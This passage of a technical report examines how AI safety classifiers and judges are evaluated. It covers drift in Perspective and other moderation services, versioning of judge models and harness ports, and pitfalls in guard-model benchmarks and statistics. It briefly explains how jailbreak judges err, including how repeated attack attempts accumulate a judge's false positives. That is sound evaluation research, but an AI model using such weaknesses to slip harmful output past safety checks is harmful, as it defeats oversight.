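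Drift also changed rankings within months. HELM adds models over time and keeps the scores each one received when it joined. The benchmark was about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023. HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of continuations that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place (the least toxic model is first) because its rate fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% and dropped three places. Rates in that part of the table were so close that a 1.7-point drop moved a model twelve places, but the least toxic models hardly moved.

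A new method can look better than it is if it is compared with rivals' old scores. Yang and colleagues compared UDDIA, their method for making a language model less toxic, with rival methods using results from an earlier publication instead of scoring the rivals' texts again. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything a few months after the UDDIA paper came out, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. But UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in its own paper, presumably because the rivals' older scores fell further.

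### Old prompt scores with new response scores

RealToxicityPrompts results are usually reported separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Most researchers sort the prompts by the scores published in 2020 but score their model's continuations with the current version of Perspective, so they use two definitions of toxicity in the same table.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, and the old version of the service classed 200 of them as toxic. The new version classes 100 of those as harmless. The tested model writes a toxic continuation for 60% of the prompts still classed as toxic, 10% of the reclassified ones and 5% of the other 800.

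| Share of continuations that are toxic | Prompts sorted by old scores | Prompts sorted by new scores |
|---|---|---|
| After toxic prompts | 35% | 60% |
| After non-toxic prompts | 5% | 5.6% |

Both rates rise when the prompts are sorted by the new scores, although no continuation has changed. The reclassified prompts had been lowering the toxic group's average, and they slightly raise the average of the group they join. In the real data, Pozzobon and colleagues also found that toxicity rose when they rescored the prompts as well as the continuations, and that it rose most for toxic prompts. Someone who keeps the 2020 prompt scores will therefore tend to underestimate how toxic a model's continuations of toxic prompts are.

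### The shutdown and the archived scores

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will end the service after 31 December 2026 and will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, so as of early December, only teams that already have access can rescore old texts, and they have less than four weeks left.

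In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) counted 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions and 29 to filter training data. Most of the rest tested Perspective itself. The true number is probably higher, because they couldn't retrieve 57 of the papers they looked for and found 12 of the 241 only by tracing where datasets came from. They criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a changelog. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned users that it couldn't announce them all.

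Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on 77 public datasets and published its scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare that dataset's 2020 scores with its 2026 scores. They can also run a new detector on any of the 77 datasets to see where it disagrees with Perspective, or check whether an old finding about one of the datasets holds under Perspective's last version.

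The archive can't score new text. If a laboratory releases a chatbot in 2027, nobody will be able to measure its toxicity with Perspective and compare it with the published rates for older chatbots. A team could train an imitation on the 5.9 million scores, but that would be a reimplementation with its own errors.

The archive also can't recover the versions that produced most of the published results. Hartmann and colleagues collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Perspective doesn't reveal which model version it is running, so they recorded the time of each request. If Jigsaw retrained the model in July, the archive contains scores from two versions. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* still hosts Pozzobon and colleagues' data for the early 2023 version, including the rescored HELM texts. Results from other years that nobody rescored can't be checked.

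For copyright and privacy reasons, the archive contains record identifiers and scores but no texts, so users have to fetch each dataset from its original source. Some datasets come from social media platforms, where posts may have disappeared.

### Drift when the weights stay the same

An evaluator who downloads a guard avoids silent retraining, but the guard's verdicts can still change. The repository may get a new template, as Llama Guard 2's did a day after release. A library upgrade may change a default setting or how the program builds the prompt. The serving software may handle batches differently, and another graphics card may round numbers differently.

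Pinning the model revision and every library version removes most of these causes, but some chat templates also insert the current date into the prompt. The evaluator has to set that date to a constant value separately.

The number format of the weights must also be held constant. Many users run compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits, and a program may pick a format by default. AdversariaLLM requires users to choose the format explicitly because it can affect how robust a model is to attacks.

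It is hard to say how large local drift is in practice, because the evidence consists of single incidents such as the Llama Guard 2 template, and nobody seems to have done for a downloaded guard what Pozzobon and colleagues did for Perspective. Young's template test suggests that an edited template might be harmless for Qwen3Guard but ruin a comparison that uses ShieldGemma. Rounding differences should matter much less, because they can only change the labels of texts very close to the threshold.

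Local drift is easier to fix than drift in a hosted service because the evaluator can find the cause and undo it. Suppose a guard flagged 12% of a saved set of responses last year and flags 15% now. The team can restore the old library, then the old template, then the old number format, one at a time, until the rate returns to 12%. By contrast, when the UDDIA score fell by almost ten points, Pozzobon and colleagues could only look for an announcement that explained the change, and they didn't find one.

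### Judges that lose their model

A prompted judge combines a grading prompt, which its authors can publish, with a general model that often belongs to a company. When the company retires the model, only the prompt is still available. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for benchmarks that compare the quality of chatbots' answers, gives GPT-4o as an example. Several well-known benchmarks used it as a judge, and OpenAI is retiring it. Inspect Evals' port of StrongREJECT also uses GPT-4o by default.

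Evaluators are safest when calls to an old model fail, because then everybody notices. Sometimes the provider sends the calls to another model instead. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, customers who used version 0613 of GPT-3.5 Turbo and had left automatic updates on would be moved to version 0125 starting on 13 November 2024. That was more than two months before the old version's retirement. The IntentionAnalysis judge originally ran on version 0613. A team running it through Microsoft that month with automatic updates on could have graded half of its responses with one model and half with another, without changing its code.

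Google appears to have done something similar. According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. If so, an old judging script that names Gemini 2.5 Pro may still run but return grades from a different model. Some request settings have also stopped working, which might at least cause a visible error.

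A wrapper can also substitute a model, though JudgeZoo warns its user when it does.

Using an open-weight model as the judge avoids the problem, since nobody can withdraw a copy the evaluator has already downloaded. In one comparison, an open model matched a closed one, despite the usual objection that open models are worse judges. Lushtaku and colleagues compared several judges with people's preferences between pairs of answers. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B reached a kappa of 0.17, the same as the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash, and cost about half as much ($0.25 against $0.47 per thousand judgements). Both kappas are low, but the task is very subjective. When the researchers relabelled 200 examples by hand, their own agreement was only 0.2.

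This tested which answer people prefer, which is a different task from deciding whether a response helps someone make a weapon. A team would need to repeat the comparison on harmful requests before switching its judge. Still, the result gives no reason to think a good judge must be closed.

### How moderation services name and retire versions

Moderation services differ in how much control they give users over versions. Perspective gives none. OpenAI used to offer its text moderation model under two names. According to an old comment in its Python library on GitHub, OpenAI upgraded "text-moderation-latest" automatically but promised advance notice before changing "text-moderation-stable". There was also a numbered version, 007.

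The stable name protected users from surprise upgrades but not from retirement. OpenAI gave six months' notice in April 2025 and shut down all three names on 27 October 2025, according to its *Deprecations* page, which recommended omni-moderation as the replacement. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes omni-moderation as a new model that builds on GPT-4o, accepts images and is more accurate, especially in languages other than English. Because it is a different detector, a benchmark that had used the numbered version for years could not continue its series of results just by changing the model's name.

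OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, for users who want consistent behaviour, although Hartmann and colleagues object that omni-moderation, too, has only a "latest" name behind which the model may change. It is the only dated version on the page, so the "latest" name has probably pointed to the same model for more than two years. That could change, because OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, and warns that thresholds based on the category scores may need recalibration. An evaluator should therefore use the dated name, which costs nothing.

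Microsoft's arrangements are less clear. For Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft dates each version of the interface and announced in October 2024 that it would support only the three newest. A dated version guarantees the format of requests and replies, but the classifier behind it could still change. According to *updates to content filtering*, a forum answer on Microsoft's site, Microsoft can adjust the classifiers in Azure OpenAI's separate content filter without a new interface version, and it publishes no changelog for them.

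| Service | Can users fix the model version? | Notice of changes | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | No | Some updates only | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI text-moderation | Yes, by number; "stable" changed only after notice | None promised for "latest" | All names shut down on 27 October 2025, after six months' notice |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Yes, by date | General warning of continuous upgrades | Notice by email and in the documentation |
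| Azure AI Content Safety | Interface version only, as far as Microsoft documents | Release notes | Support ends for old interface versions |
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Apparently not | No public changelog | Not specified |

Wrappers can lag behind these changes. In August 2026, any-guardrail's *OpenAI Moderation* page still listed "text-moderation-latest" as a supported model, ten months after OpenAI shut it down. A user who chose it would presumably get an error, which is inconvenient but can't corrupt results.

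### Versions of the port itself

The maintainers of a port can also change it by fixing bugs, updating prompts or replacing datasets. Two teams that ran "the Inspect Evals version" of a benchmark six months apart may therefore have run different tests. Since 18 February 2026, Inspect Evals has marked such changes with a version number and letter, such as 3-A.

Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could make results incomparable with earlier ones. Examples are a bug fix that affects results, a new scoring rule, a different dataset and an edited prompt. The letter advances when a change affects how users call the task, such as renaming the option "max_toks" to "max_tokens" or adding an option to shuffle the questions. A change that does both moves a task from 1-C to 2-D. If StrongREJECT's port does omit the subtraction described earlier, adding it would raise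 the number. Renaming the option that selects the judge would change only the letter.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* takes its example from MLE-bench, which enters models in machine-learning competitions. Version 3-A, of 19 February 2026, dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B gave models more time on each task. If someone tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4, the extra time could account for part or all of GPT-5's lead.

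The team can fix this either by running GPT-4o again on version 4 or by installing the old code and running GPT-5 on version 3. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to find and install the last commit before a version change. It reports that GPT-4o scored above the median competitor in 59% of competitions on version 4 and 45% on version 3, and attributes the gap to the longer time limit. But each figure has a standard error of more than 10 points, so chance alone could easily produce that gap. Even when a version change is clearly documented, it may not be the cause of a difference in scores.

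In safety evaluations, a team often doesn't need to run the tested models again. If only the judge or the scoring rule changed, it can regrade its saved responses. It needs new responses only if the requests or the models' settings changed.

The version number in a task's log covers the task's code, but the judge may be a hosted model that changes without any edit to that code. If Microsoft or Google redirects the judge's calls to another model, the log will show version 3 both before and after. The guide to running old versions would treat those results as comparable because their version numbers match. A template in a downloaded guard's repository can also change without a new version number, unless the task pins the revision.

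The version number also depends on people noticing that a change affects results. A contributor who tidied up a parser without realising that it now read some garbled replies as "safe" would have no reason to raise the number. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used harness, has a similar rule and the same weakness. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its contributors raise a task's version after any breaking change and record the date and a description. Most official detector releases lack even an imperfect changelog like this, and outsiders can also read every edit to the harness's code.

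### What each route lets an evaluator keep

| Route | What the evaluator can pin | Who announces changes | What remains after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted detector without versions | Nothing | The provider, if it chooses | Saved texts and scores |
| Hosted detector with dated versions | The model, until retirement | The provider | Saved texts and scores |
| Authors' code and downloaded weights | Weights, template and libraries | Often nobody, though the repository records edits | A working detector |
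| Wrapper around downloaded weights | The same, plus the wrapper's version | The wrapper's maintainers, for their own code | A working detector |
| Port with a hosted judge | The port's code, and the judge until retirement | The harness's maintainers for the code, the provider for the judge | The grading prompt and saved results |
| Port with a downloaded judge | Port, weights and libraries | The harness's maintainers, for their own code | A working port |

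Results from code that calls a hosted judge can change over time roughly as much as those from a hosted detector. This applies to both reimplementations and official releases, such as StrongREJECT's rubric judge, so the choice between them makes little difference in this case.

When the weights are local, the official release usually changes less than the port. WildGuard's code went months without a change, while MLE-bench went through two comparability versions in eight days. Frequent changes are less of a problem if every version is numbered and an old one can be restored with a single command. A dormant release can become incompatible with the libraries it needs as they change. In both cases, evaluators are safe only after saving a copy of everything, since an author can delete a repository just as a company can close a service.

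### Catching drift with a control set

An evaluator who can't pin a detector's version can at least check whether it has changed. For benchmarks that keep adding models, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the maintainers send to the detector each time they add a model. If the results on these texts haven't changed, the maintainers can add the new model's results to the table. If they have changed, the maintainers rescore every earlier model's responses or, where that isn't possible, mark the old results as outdated or remove them.

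Rescoring requires the saved responses. For HELM, that is about 185,000 texts, from 37 models given 1,000 prompts each, with five continuations per prompt. The detector has to score them all again, but the tested models, some of which may no longer exist, don't have to be rerun.

The choice of texts in a control set matters more than their number. In RealToxicityPrompts, nearly half of the prompts that Perspective labeled toxic in 2020 had lost that label by 2023, but only 0.3% of the non-toxic ones had gained it. A control set of 50 random non-toxic prompts would have had only a 14% chance of containing a changed label, while five random toxic prompts would have had about a 95% chance. The next update could change labels in either direction, so the set should include both toxic and non-toxic texts, as well as some close to the threshold.

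Comparing scores is better than comparing labels, because an update can move a score from 0.87 to 0.60 without changing the label. Some services return slightly different scores for the same text from one call to the next. The maintainers should score the set twice on the first day to measure this variation, and treat only larger differences as drift.

Rerunning a control set can show that something changed since the last check, but not when. If the maintainers run it in January and June and the scores differ, every result from the months between is suspect. Running the set immediately before and after grading each new model is safer, and would also catch an update in the middle of a run. The same routine works for a downloaded guard, where it can reveal unexpected effects from a date in the template or a library upgrade.

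### The cost of pinning

Pinning the 2020 version of Perspective would have preserved its errors, just as pinning Llama Guard 2 on its first day would have preserved the faulty template. A pinned model may also make more errors over time, because people invent slurs and coded phrases that weren't in its training data. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective to keep up with new language, but they object that it didn't tell users which version they were getting.

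A detector's constant error affects all the tested models equally only if they write similar texts. Suppose a pinned detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers that contain certain foreign names. If such answers make up 5% of model A's output and 40% of model B's, the error adds half a point to A's toxicity rate and four points to B's. A newer model that serves more countries would look more toxic than its predecessor for that reason alone.

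Benchmark maintainers can reduce this problem by temporarily running the pinned detector and the current one side by side. The pinned version continues the old series, and the current one shows how much of the old series was error. This doubles the grading but not the generation of responses, which is usually the more expensive part. If the detector is hosted, they have to do this before the provider retires the old version. For text-moderation, that meant the six months before 27 October 2025. Anyone who waited longer has no overlap connecting the old results to the new ones.

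## When two detectors' scores can be compared

To find out which of two guards is better, an evaluator has to decide what to hold constant. They can run each guard with the template, policy and threshold its authors prescribe, or give both guards the same policy, threshold and parser. Both comparisons are fair in a sense, but they measure different things.

Comparing detectors in their native configurations shows which product works better as shipped, which is what a buyer wants to know. It doesn't show which model better separates harmful texts from harmless ones, because a good model can ship with a bad threshold. In an earlier test, ShieldGemma ranked harmful responses well but caught few of them at a threshold of 0.5, so it could lose a native comparison that it would win with a lower threshold.

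The same setting can suit one guard and harm another, so running both under identical settings may not isolate the effect of their weights. In the template test described earlier, changing the template moved ShieldGemma's accuracy by up to 21 points and Qwen3Guard's by one, so the gap between them depends heavily on the evaluator's choice of template. It's usually better to match the guards' error rates than their settings. The evaluator can set each guard's threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of harmless validation texts, and then compare how many harmful texts each guard catches. This only works for guards that return a score.

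### Guards trained on different policies

Neither approach works well when the detectors have learned different definitions of harm. Inan and colleagues had this problem in 2023 when they compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons in Meta's test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.798 and OpenAI's service had 0.035. The service had no category for weapons, so its low score mostly reflects OpenAI's policy at the time. On OpenAI's own dataset, the service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard.

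Giving every guard the same policy looks like the obvious remedy, and Inan and colleagues tried versions of it on OpenAI's dataset:

| Detector | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's service | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 |

The detectors' ranking depends on how much of OpenAI's policy the prompt contains. The last row shows the score a user could get by writing two to four examples for each category. It's hard to say whether those examples give an unfair advantage, since OpenAI had already trained its own model on a policy that matches the dataset.

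Some guards can't take a new policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, notes that OpenAI publishes its moderation categories but not where it draws the line within them. WildGuard's standard prompt has no place for a policy. Hoover and colleagues rewrote that prompt to include one, and WildGuard then averaged an F1 of 20.9% on their test of company rules, compared with 80.0% on six safety benchmarks. Like Llama Guard's 13.1% on the same test, the low score is weak evidence of how well the guard does its usual job.

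The test labels follow a policy too. *CourtGuard* (2026) audits samples whose original labels contradicted the study's policy, and stresses that changing such a label doesn't mean the original was wrong. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 samples from nine datasets under a single 15-category taxonomy. This removes conflicts between the datasets but favours any guard whose training policy resembles the new taxonomy.

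### Fourteen guards on 79,331 texts

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) compared 14 open guards on texts from four public datasets. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali ran most guards with default settings and turned sampling off. They ranked the guards by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came first. The researchers concluded that larger guards such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard miss up to 75% of unsafe content.

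Qwen3Guard's first place depends on a parsing rule. The guard has three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. They report that counting it as safe drops Qwen3Guard from first to tenth. The table includes both versions, and the accuracy in the second row is calculated from their other figures. The last row is for a program that flags every text.

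| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" = unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" = safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 61.3% | 67.8% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 46.8% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 54.7% | 70.7% | 54.7% |

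A program that labels every text unsafe would rank first by recall. It would also beat eight of the 14 guards by F1, because more than half of the texts are unsafe. By accuracy, Nemotron ranks first and Qwen3Guard fifth, and the rule for handling "controversial" labels matters much less.

The labels are a bigger problem. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 85% of the texts and all of the safe ones, and its labels come from Perspective. Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective's scores for the prompt and its continuation on each of seven scales, and labeled the text unsafe if the highest average exceeded 0.5. But they also write that they evaluated only prompts. If the guards never saw the continuations, a harmless prompt (0.2) with a toxic continuation (0.9) would average 0.55 and be labeled unsafe, and a guard that correctly passed the prompt would be counted as missing an unsafe text. The scores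 also presumably date from 2020, and by 2023 nearly half of the dataset's prompts that Perspective had rated toxic no longer received that rating.

Harsh and colleagues varied the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 and report that the ranking was stable. The top places by recall were stable, but by F1, Qwen3Guard drops from first at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7, behind even Llama Guard 4.

Policy differences probably explain much of Llama Guard 4's low recall. It caught 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones and 19% of the harassing ones, and its 14 categories include neither profanity nor harassment. Nemotron's categories include both, and it caught 85% of the profane texts and 76% of the harassing ones. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard matches keywords instead of understanding the text, but the difference in categories is a simpler explanation. A company that wants to block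 swearing should still prefer Nemotron, but the result doesn't show that Llama Guard fails at the task Meta trained it for.

Two other guards ran under conditions that readers can't fully check. For gpt-oss-safeguard, Harsh and colleagues wrote policies for each category of harm but didn't print them, so the model's 25% recall could be due to the policies. GuardReasoner, which normally reasons before it answers, got a simplified prompt that asked for one word. Hoover and colleagues found that without its reasoning, the larger 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner's average F1 fell from 81.5% to 75.1%.

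GuardReasoner's results also seem to leave out many texts. Its recall of 51.1% implies that it missed 48.9% of the unsafe texts, but another table in the paper puts the share missed at 39.0%. These figures can both be right if only the recall excludes texts with unreadable verdicts. In that case, about a fifth of the unsafe texts had unreadable verdicts. Counting those texts as misses would lower GuardReasoner's recall to 41% and its rank from tenth to eleventh. Counting them as flagged would raise its recall to 61% and its rank to eighth.

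One of Qwen3Guard's results may have a similar fault. The guard caught every HarmBench prompt but only 84 of the 154 from StrongREJECT, while five other guards caught all 154. Harsh and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, but the raw outputs are worth checking for a parsing error.

### Artificial Analysis's four groups

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a 2026 comparison that is much more open about its settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, but says that it conducted the analysis independently. Every guard classified the same 7,232 prompts with sampling off. Artificial Analysis sorted the guards by how much of the prompt it had to supply:

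| Group | Guards | Text written by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5, OpenAI's omni-moderation | None |
| Vendor's template | Two older Nemotron guards, WildGuard | None |
| Bring your own policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma 9B | The policy |
| Classifier prompt | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | The whole instruction |

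The last group contains general models with no official safety template. Artificial Analysis sensibly labels these rows exploratory and says they aren't official safety-classifier configurations.

The difference between the scores of gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard combines the effects of the extra safety training and the prompt. gpt-oss-safeguard got a detailed policy with definitions, nine kinds of violation and six worked examples, while gpt-oss got a short instruction. Running gpt-oss with the longer policy would separate the two effects.

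The rankings between the first and third groups could also depend on Artificial Analysis's wording. All three of its policies include an instruction for the guard to allow educational, fictional or news-related mentions of dangerous subjects. XSTest, one of the three test sets, tests this with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words. Artificial Analysis couldn't give Llama Guard the same instruction without changing Llama Guard's native configuration. XSTest supplies only 450 of the 7,232 prompts, but it determines a third of the headline score because each test set has equal weight.

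The policies may also have lowered some guards' scores. ShieldGemma's policy covers more kinds of harm than the four the model is advertised as detecting, as Artificial Analysis acknowledges. Granite Guardian's instructions are to judge whether "the last assistant's text" meets the criteria, although the text comes from the user. This mistake may well have made no difference, but a test with corrected wording would show whether it did.

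Artificial Analysis publishes these prompts in full, so anyone can run that test. It describes the parsing much more briefly and doesn't mention Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. Readers need to know which rule it used for that label, because Harsh and colleagues found a 37-point difference in recall between rules.

The comparisons within the native group are the most useful to a buyer because the vendors wrote all of the text. They apply only to checking users' prompts. Artificial Analysis did not score responses, so its ranking is a poor guide to choosing a judge.

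### When a guard's authors test its rivals

Most published comparisons come from people who have just built a guard model and want to show that it beats the others. They know how to get the best results from their own model and have less reason to spend a week getting a rival's template right.

A detector can gain an advantage just from how its threshold is set. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a guard that reads the internal signals of the chatbot it protects. Its developers calibrated its thresholds on held-out validation data but ran most rivals at their default settings. Tuning on held-out data is legitimate, but a buyer could tune the rivals as well as PGuard, and ShieldGemma shows how much that can matter. A fair test would either tune every guard that returns a score or tune none of them.

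In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) test a guard that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. For rivals with three labels, they counted the middle label first as safe and then as unsafe, and reported the better result. Choosing the rule on the test data slightly raises the rivals' scores, which biases the comparison against StepGuard.

Comparing two detectors' scores can be misleading when the detectors were built for different purposes. On one test of agents' tool calls, Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 0 and StepGuard scored 93.0%. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard to detect harmful content, but the test is mostly about agents obeying instructions that someone has planted in their data. The result is a good reason not to use a content guard to catch that behavior, but it isn't evidence that Qwen3Guard is bad at detecting harmful content.

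Adding a new test set can change which detector has the higher average. Hoover and colleagues report that DynaGuard 8B is the best model across all their tasks, with an average F1 of 79.7% against 71.6% for GuardReasoner 8B. On the six existing safety benchmarks alone, GuardReasoner is slightly ahead, at 81.5% against 81.1%. DynaGuard's lead comes from Hoover and colleagues' own test of company rules.

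Copying a competing detector's score from an earlier paper avoids the risk of running that detector incorrectly, but it has drawbacks. *AEGIS* (2024) took Perspective's results on two datasets from the Llama Guard paper. That paper printed only the AUPRC, so *AEGIS* couldn't report Perspective's F1. Google could also have retrained Perspective between the two papers. Meta, a competitor of Google, produced the original results, and any mistake in its setup would have carried over to *AEGIS*.

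A copied score also comes without the verdicts on individual texts, which rules out the paired test described below. It's better to run the rival detector and print its published score next to the new one. Hoover and colleagues did this with NemoGuard and noticed that the F1 they had measured for it on one benchmark was 13 points too low.

### Variation between repeated runs

The same guard can get different scores on the same texts if its decoder samples at random. Hoover and colleagues ran each benchmark two to six times and reported the standard deviation of F1, in percentage points:

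| Guard | Six safety benchmarks | Company rules |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 0.1–0.5 | 0.4 |
| WildGuard | 0.3–1.9 | 18.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.5–1.9 | 5.7 |
| NemoGuard | 1.5–7.7 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 5.3–11.2 | 11.9 |

WildGuard is stable on the safety benchmarks but very unstable on the company rules, so stability depends on the task as well as the guard. The company rules required an unfamiliar prompt, which may have left many of WildGuard's scores close to the threshold.

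Some of the differences between guards in this study are smaller than their standard errors. On SafeRLHF, NemoGuard scored 53.9% and ShieldGemma 50.2%, each averaged over three runs. With standard deviations of 7.5 and 10.4 points, the standard error of the 3.7-point difference is √((7.5² + 10.4²) / 3), or 7.4 points, so another three runs of each could easily reverse the order.

Turning sampling off removes most of this variation. Zheng and colleagues ran their tests of individual agent actions three times with sampling off, restarting the server before each run, and every standard deviation was below one point. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of guards that reason before answering, also found that runs typically differed by less than half a point.

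*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models as judges by repeating identical inputs and by changing only the blank lines, spacing or indentation. On most of the benchmarks, the judges did worst after these layout changes, worse even than after paraphrasing. Most benchmarks were tested with only ten items, so one changed verdict moves those scores by ten points. Still, the finding suggests that rerunning the same file can miss a sensitivity to formatting that would appear if a wrapper laid out the text differently.

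### When a two-point gap means nothing

Suppose two detectors, A and B, classify the same 1,000 texts with sampling off. A gets 840 right and B gets 820. Whether chance could explain the gap of two percentage points depends on how often the detectors disagree, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
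| Guards that often disagree | 730 | 110 | 90 | 70 | 0.18 |
| Guards that rarely disagree | 815 | 25 | 5 | 155 | 0.0003 |

McNemar's test ignores the texts that both guards got right or both got wrong, because these can't favour either guard. If the guards were equally good, each remaining text would be like a coin flip. With b texts that only A got right and c that only B got right, where b is the larger number, the exact p-value is:

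p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c flips of a fair coin)

Equally good guards would produce a split at least as uneven as 110 to 90 about 18% of the time, so the gap in the first row is weak evidence that A is better. They would produce a split at least as uneven as the second row's 25 to 5 only about 0.03% of the time. An evaluator who copied a score would have only the two accuracies, so they would have to treat the samples as independent and would get a p-value of about 0.23 for both rows. If the guards kept disagreeing as often as in the first row, the evaluator would need about 1,900 texts before a two-point gap reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

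The test compares accuracy, so an evaluator who cares about F1 should instead resample the texts many times, keeping both guards' verdicts on each text together, and count how often which guard scores higher changes. One run isn't enough for a guard that samples its answers. In a table of 14 guards, four or five of the 91 pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if all the guards were equally good.

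In a very large test, chance is no longer the main concern. If two guards disagree on a fifth of 79,331 texts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.16 points, so almost any visible gap is statistically significant. But in the study by Harsh and colleagues, the rule for handling the "controversial" label changed Qwen3Guard's accuracy by 2.6 points, and the guards ranked second to fifth by accuracy are within 1.2 points of one another. More data can't settle their order, because it depends on which rule the evaluator chose.

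### Agreeing with the original and being right

A conformance test can show that a reimplementation matches the authors' released detector, but checking whether either one classifies correctly requires human-labeled examples.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measures both how closely a copy of the HarmBench classifier matches the original and how accurate the copy is. The test set contains 596 pairs of requests and responses, each labelled by three people, and the majority label is treated as correct. Gao ran a compressed copy to fit the classifier on a small graphics card. It gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of the responses, or all but about eight, so it would pass almost any conformance test. But it agreed with the human majority on only 90.1%, so it was wrong about 59 times.

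A port that corrected 30 of the original detector's errors and made no new ones would be right on 95% of the responses but agree with the original on only about 95% of them. A team should use a faithful copy to compare its results with published ones, and the corrected port to measure how often a model complies with harmful requests.

Gao also tested three small general models as prompted judges. By the human labels, 45% of the responses were harmful. The last column shows the attack success rate based on each judge's labels, calculated from Gao's figures.

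| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A paper could therefore report the same set of responses as 53% or 3% harmful. Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the true rate. For Qwen2.5-7B it lowers a rate of 8% that is already too low, because that judge's main fault is missing harmful responses.

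The comparison puts the prompted judges at a disadvantage because Gao didn't tune their prompt or use large models, and HarmBench's developers made the test set to validate their own classifier. The comparison shows that an unchecked prompted judge can be very wrong, but not that fine-tuned judges are generally better.

The classifier's 90% doesn't carry over to other responses either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than guessing on average.

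People in the study reviewed only responses that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had already flagged, and they considered just 1,437 of them harmful. The rest were false positives for that judge, which makes them much harder to classify than ordinary refusals. The figures therefore describe how judges handle difficult cases, and they can't show how much harm StrongREJECT's judge missed. Difficult cases matter a great deal for attacks that try thousands of variations and keep any response a judge flags, because these attacks accumulate the judge's false positives.

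### Refusals that the guard didn't make

Some studies test a guard by placing it in front of a chatbot and measuring how often the whole system refuses harmful requests. The chatbot would refuse many of these requests without the guard, so even a useless guard can get a high score.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the guard's blocks separately from the chatbot's own refusals. When a guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message without calling the chatbot. They counted these messages by exact match and used a judge to count the chatbot's refusals among the remaining responses. This analysis requires only the saved responses.

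They tested WildGuard with two chatbots, using 100 harmful requests in each condition, and varied what the guard could read:

| What WildGuard read | Guard's blocks | Chatbot's refusals | Guard's share |
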